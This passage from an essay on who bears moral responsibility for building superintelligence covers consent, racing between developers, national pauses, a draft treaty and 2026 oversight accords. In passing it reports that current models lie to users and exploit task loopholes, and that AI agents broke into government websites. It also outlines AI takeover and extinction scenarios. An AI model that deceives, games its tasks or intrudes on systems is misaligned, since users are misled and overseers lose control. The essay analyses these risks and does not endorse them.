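A heart patient who chooses an operation risks her own life for her own benefit. Humanity's choice is similar only if one ignores the differences between people. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch of advanced AI, while the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting. An 80-year-old may therefore reasonably want to take a risk that her granddaughter should refuse.

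The dam operator can explain herself to the surviving villagers after a flood, but if superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to hear an explanation, so people would need to hear it before the launch. Häggström asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He does not think each person should have a veto, because that would in effect forbid any project that affects many people. In *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all.

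Majority consent would make the decision much easier to defend, but it would still differ from a single patient's consent. If 60% of voters chose to launch, the other 40% would face the same risk of death against their will, and young children would face it without having a vote.

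## Who makes the decision to build advanced AI, and who answers for it?

Humanity has never voted on whether to build superintelligence, and no existing institution could hold such a vote or enforce the result. Companies decide what to build and governments decide what to allow. Both watch their competitors closely, and they may end up with an outcome that none of them wanted.

### A future that almost nobody chose

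In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The rise of farming is one example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland could feed more people, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

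According to Assadi, any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that help one country compete but have bad effects in the long run.
- Strong coordination between countries could achieve the same without a world government. Countries have already worked together to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.
- A strong defensive advantage would let a country safely ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this advantage until farmers learned to cross the ocean.

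If humanity cannot avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these, the probability of such a future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the others)

For example, someone who puts these three conditions at 70%, 60% and 70% should think an evolutionary future at least 29% likely. If she also sees a 10% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, the figure falls to about 26%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, but uses the formula to argue that only someone very confident that at least one condition won't hold can dismiss an evolutionary future.

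Assadi's term covers only futures in which humanity survives, but many extinction risks involve the same kind of problem. Each actor gains from doing something whose harms fall partly on everyone else. Scher and colleagues think AI developers who worry about catastrophe are in this position.

Each condition would also change how the responsibility principle applies. A world government would be a group agent, and if it could stop every developer, it would have a safe alternative. Strong coordination would give countries a joint alternative they could carry out. If a country could defend itself against anyone else's superintelligence, it could keep its own people safe from superintelligence by not building one.

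Without any of these conditions, humanity is an unorganised collective, like the three boat owners who poisoned the lake, so the responsibility principle does not apply to it. Some of its members may still be responsible. Early farmers could not have known where farming would lead, but many of the people who make decisions about AI have heard the warnings.

Human extinction could happen without anyone intending it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill almost everyone by who, if anyone, intended to kill. In its scenario where no one intends the deaths, robots take over most jobs and gain legal rights, and solar panels become more profitable than crops. Owners cover their farmland with panels, and most people starve.

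Lack of intention would not excuse these landowners if they knew that people might starve. But no single owner could be sure that keeping her own field would prevent a famine, so only accounts of responsibility that compare chances could hold her responsible.

### If one company stops

AI companies are group agents, and some of their leaders have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Any of these companies could decide not to build superintelligence. Whether that is a safe alternative depends on how the outcome is described. Not building it would certainly prevent "our system kills everyone", but might not prevent "superintelligence kills everyone", because a rival may build one instead.

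The narrower description has some merit. The woman who drove to the shops cannot excuse herself by saying that another car might have hit the cyclist, but she wasn't racing other drivers towards him. If a rival would soon have built the same thing, the company's decision mostly determined whose system would kill everyone, which matters little to people who want to live.

On the narrower description, the responsibility principle applies to any company that knows the risk and whose system kills everyone. It doesn't apply to a company with determined rivals on the wider description, though Braham and van Hees would still hold that company responsible if it could reasonably have avoided being a cause.

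Some companies can argue that a careful developer makes the world safer by staying at the frontier, because it can do safety research on the most capable models, set standards that others copy, and persuade governments to regulate. This is a stronger defence than "someone else will do it". The dam engineer with a careless colleague had a similar reason to clear the channel herself.

To see when this defence works, suppose that somebody will certainly build superintelligence and only the first one matters. A careful company's system would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a rival's would have a 15% chance. If the company stays in the race, it has a 40% chance of finishing first, so the total risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15%, or 11%, compared with 15% if it leaves.

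But the company's presence may make everyone hurry. If this raises the two risks to 7% and 21%, the total risk if it stays is 0.4 × 7% + 0.6 × 21%, or 15.4%. Staying is then slightly more dangerous than leaving, even though the company's own risk is still a third of its rivals'.

If 11% is the right figure and the only alternative is to leave, the company is not to blame for extinction on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, even if its own system causes it. Beckers's definition doesn't make it responsible either. But the company has other options, such as staying at the frontier and publicly offering to stop if its rivals do. If that would bring the risk below 11%, the company is responsible for not having tried it.

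Scher and colleagues reject the idea that a careful developer could make superintelligence safe enough, because nobody yet knows how to align it with human values. They point out that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. If they are right, the careful company's 5% should be much closer to its rivals' 15%, and it matters less which company wins.

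Other critics object to the arithmetic itself. They compare the company to someone who commits a murder because a more efficient murderer is on the way, and they think nobody may race to build something likely to kill everyone. Defenders compare the company to a surgeon who tries a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die.

The disagreement is partly about whether other developers can be stopped. If they can't, it is reasonable to compare a developer to a surgeon operating on a dying patient, but if governments could stop them all, the operation would be unnecessary. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would go on without him. That may be true, but if every developer reasons this way, their shared belief helps keep the race going.

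### If one country stops

A government can do more than a company because it can stop every developer in its territory at once, but this would not be safe either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without making other countries pause, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Nobody knows how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

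It's also unclear what the American government knows. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says President Trump has dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and thinks the United States cannot let China take the lead.

But a government can know about a risk even if its president does not believe in it. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his administration's new term for all artificial intelligence. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If its report describes a risk of extinction, the government will have recognized that risk, whether or not Trump believes in it. If the force avoids the subject, the government may be to blame for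 its own ignorance.

If companies built superintelligence and it caused a disaster, a government that had allowed them to build it might say that it only failed to prevent the disaster. This is a weak excuse because governments have a duty to protect their citizens. A stronger excuse is that if the government had stopped its own companies, the disaster might still have come from another country.

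### Employees, the public and a survey of experts

Employees may understand the risk as well as their managers do. An employee who resigns, as Jacob Coxon did, usually makes little difference if the company can hire a replacement, though losing a researcher with rare ideas may slow it down. If all the company's researchers refused, it could not build superintelligence, but a rival still could. Employees can also report what they see. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to uncover secret research that violated an international ban, so an employee who stayed and reported a violation might achieve more than one who left.

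Most members of the public have even less influence. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signers evidently knew about the risk, but one more signature or vote would hardly have changed that risk.

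Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may change their ratings after seeing other people's reasons. The experts considered 24 risks, including misinformation, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing a risk and how vulnerable that actor was to it.

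The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings for most of them. People affected by AI who may not use it themselves usually received 2 or 3, although the experts rated them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that affected people lack "both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks.

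These ratings are mainly about who should act, not who would be to blame for a disaster. A fire brigade, for example, is responsible for putting out fires it did not start. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high rating might mean an actor ought to lead, has the necessary skills or contributes to the harm. Of these, only causal influence resembles the responsibility principle's requirement that an agent bring about the outcome.

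The experts also gave fairly low responsibility ratings to companies that supply computing power, data and cloud services. This is surprising because proposals to stop superintelligence often depend on controlling access to computing power. A chip supplier may have less duty than a developer to investigate the developer's AI model, but it may have more power to halt development because it could stop the developer's rivals as well.

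The survey also supports the worry that racing makes AI more dangerous. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers or states at 16.6% over five years, and at about 7% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these are not estimates of extinction. They cover competition in general and don't measure how much one careful company adds to it.

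Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down bears the disadvantages itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The developers with the greatest responsibility therefore have a reason not to act on it unless someone else changes their incentives. So it matters whether they, or their governments, could stop together.

### Could they stop together?

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would create such a joint alternative. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an executive council that could later admit other countries. The coalition would ban the largest training runs and monitor any others that used more than 10²² computing operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the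 coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

The treaty depends on each country being able to check that the others comply. Large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. Research is easier to hide, and better algorithms could make a small training run more dangerous. Even with the treaty in force, a government could not be certain that nobody was building superintelligence in secret.

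Assadi describes two general obstacles to such agreements. Countries may have different information about each other's strength and may be unable to bind themselves to keep their promises. Under one proposal from work on environmental treaties, each country would deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if it broke the agreement.

Technology can help with checking, but it also creates new ways to cheat. In 2015, a programming contest asked people to write software that looked legitimate but would falsify the results of nuclear disarmament inspections. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a weapon, so a country would get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

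In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves, which was easier than it would be for countries with AI because a fisher can see when someone else's boat is in his spot, but countries cannot easily see each other's algorithms.

Cooperation began to look more plausible in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in developing advanced AI, and Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to Sputnik. If they meant it, the heads of three leading developers now know that the others would also prefer to slow down. They still need a way to commit to slowing down, and other developers would have to join them. A company that pauses for a few weeks only delays the risk, and its rivals may use the time to catch up.

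Those three companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, as did Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, lists the accord's four layers of control: companies will monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have internal teams check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and give an independent board committee the job of enforcing repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

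The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set deadlines. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to hire its auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will aim to meet by the same date.

None of the four layers limits how capable a model may be, so the accord does not give any company a safe alternative to building superintelligence. But it may change what a company knows. If an auditor reports a danger and a board committee reviews the report, the company has learned of the danger through its own procedures, and its directors will find it harder to claim later that only a few worried engineers knew.

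The United States and China have also begun to talk. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a new dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to share methods for testing advanced models and had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

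Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump called for caution but told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

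These talks could reduce the danger from particular models and accidents, but they are not the strong coordination Assadi has in mind, because neither government has agreed to give up an advantage over the other. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

The treaty is still available in one sense even if governments lack the will to sign it. The water company could have used the slow method even though its directors were never going to vote for it. Unlike that company, the American and Chinese governments are not a single agent, and neither can secure a treaty alone. But they can communicate, which the citizens in Petersson's example of a brutal regime could not, and either could offer to stop if the other stopped and allowed inspections. A government that made this offer would give up nothing unless the other side accepted.

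Such an offer would not be certain to prevent extinction, so a government that fails to make it is like Petersson's citizens who could have persuaded others to revolt but did not try. The responsibility principle does not cover that government, but the government may still be to blame if the offer had a good chance of success.

If the treaty came into force, its executive council might become a group agent, with procedures for assessing risks and deciding what to allow. If the council knew about the danger and could reliably stop all development, but approved a superintelligence that killed everyone, the responsibility principle would apply to it as it applies to the water company. No such body exists today, so each government can blame the others.

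### When the AI system makes the choice

Even if one company plainly decided to build an AI system, the system may later do something nobody programmed it to do. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* traces the debate about such cases to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. People normally hold a machine's designers, owners or operators responsible for what it does, because they control how it works. Matthias argued that this no longer seems right for a machine that learns from its own experience, and that people must either accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what these machines do, or give up the machines and their benefits.

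Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that armies should not use weapons that nobody is responsible for, because doing so would undermine the principles of just war.

The responsibility principle closes much of this gap. It requires the makers to have controlled their decision to build or release the system, but not everything the system did afterwards. If they knew they could not predict its behaviour and that it might do serious harm, they knew about the risk. Matthias's option of giving up the machine may also be a safe alternative.

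Veja reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government websites. If OpenAI knew that its agents might do this, it could have avoided the risk by not running them. If a company's superintelligence caused a disaster, the company could at least argue that a rival's might have caused the same one. OpenAI can't use that excuse for the break-ins, because no rival was about to break into the same sites.

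Danaher describes several other replies to Matthias. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think people can often trace a machine's actions back to humans. Sven Nyholm compares the machine's operators to supervisors, who answer for what their subordinates do, and other writers compare the machine to a trained animal. These comparisons suit a delivery robot better than a superintelligence, which people might be unable to supervise or train once it was running. But someone who releases a system knowing that nobody can supervise it has more to answer for.

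Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that if the harm can be traced to a human, that human is responsible, and if it cannot, it is a mistake to insist that somebody must be. This seems right for an accident nobody could have foreseen, but it would not excuse developers who had publicly warned of the disaster their system caused.

Christian List suggests that some AI systems may be similar enough to group agents to bear responsibility themselves. Even if he is right, their makers would still be responsible, just as the farmer's digging did not excuse Ruth.

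Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. She has a duty to both, so she may feel that she has wronged the one she doesn't save. Handing the choice to a machine could spare her this burden without passing it to another person. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile.

Like the choice facing Bostrom's patient with heart disease, the decision to build superintelligence may also be tragic, since people may die whether or not it is built. But people cannot leave that decision to the superintelligence, because it will not exist until somebody builds it.

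Governments could hand decisions about war to automated systems. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, national leaders program fleets of drones to attack automatically if an enemy crosses certain lines. One attack triggers another until the war kills almost everyone. If the leaders knew that automatic attacks might escalate and could have kept the decision for themselves, they could not excuse themselves by blaming the drones.

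Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent saying AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". If both governments keep to the agreement, a person will have to make the final decision to attack and answer for it.
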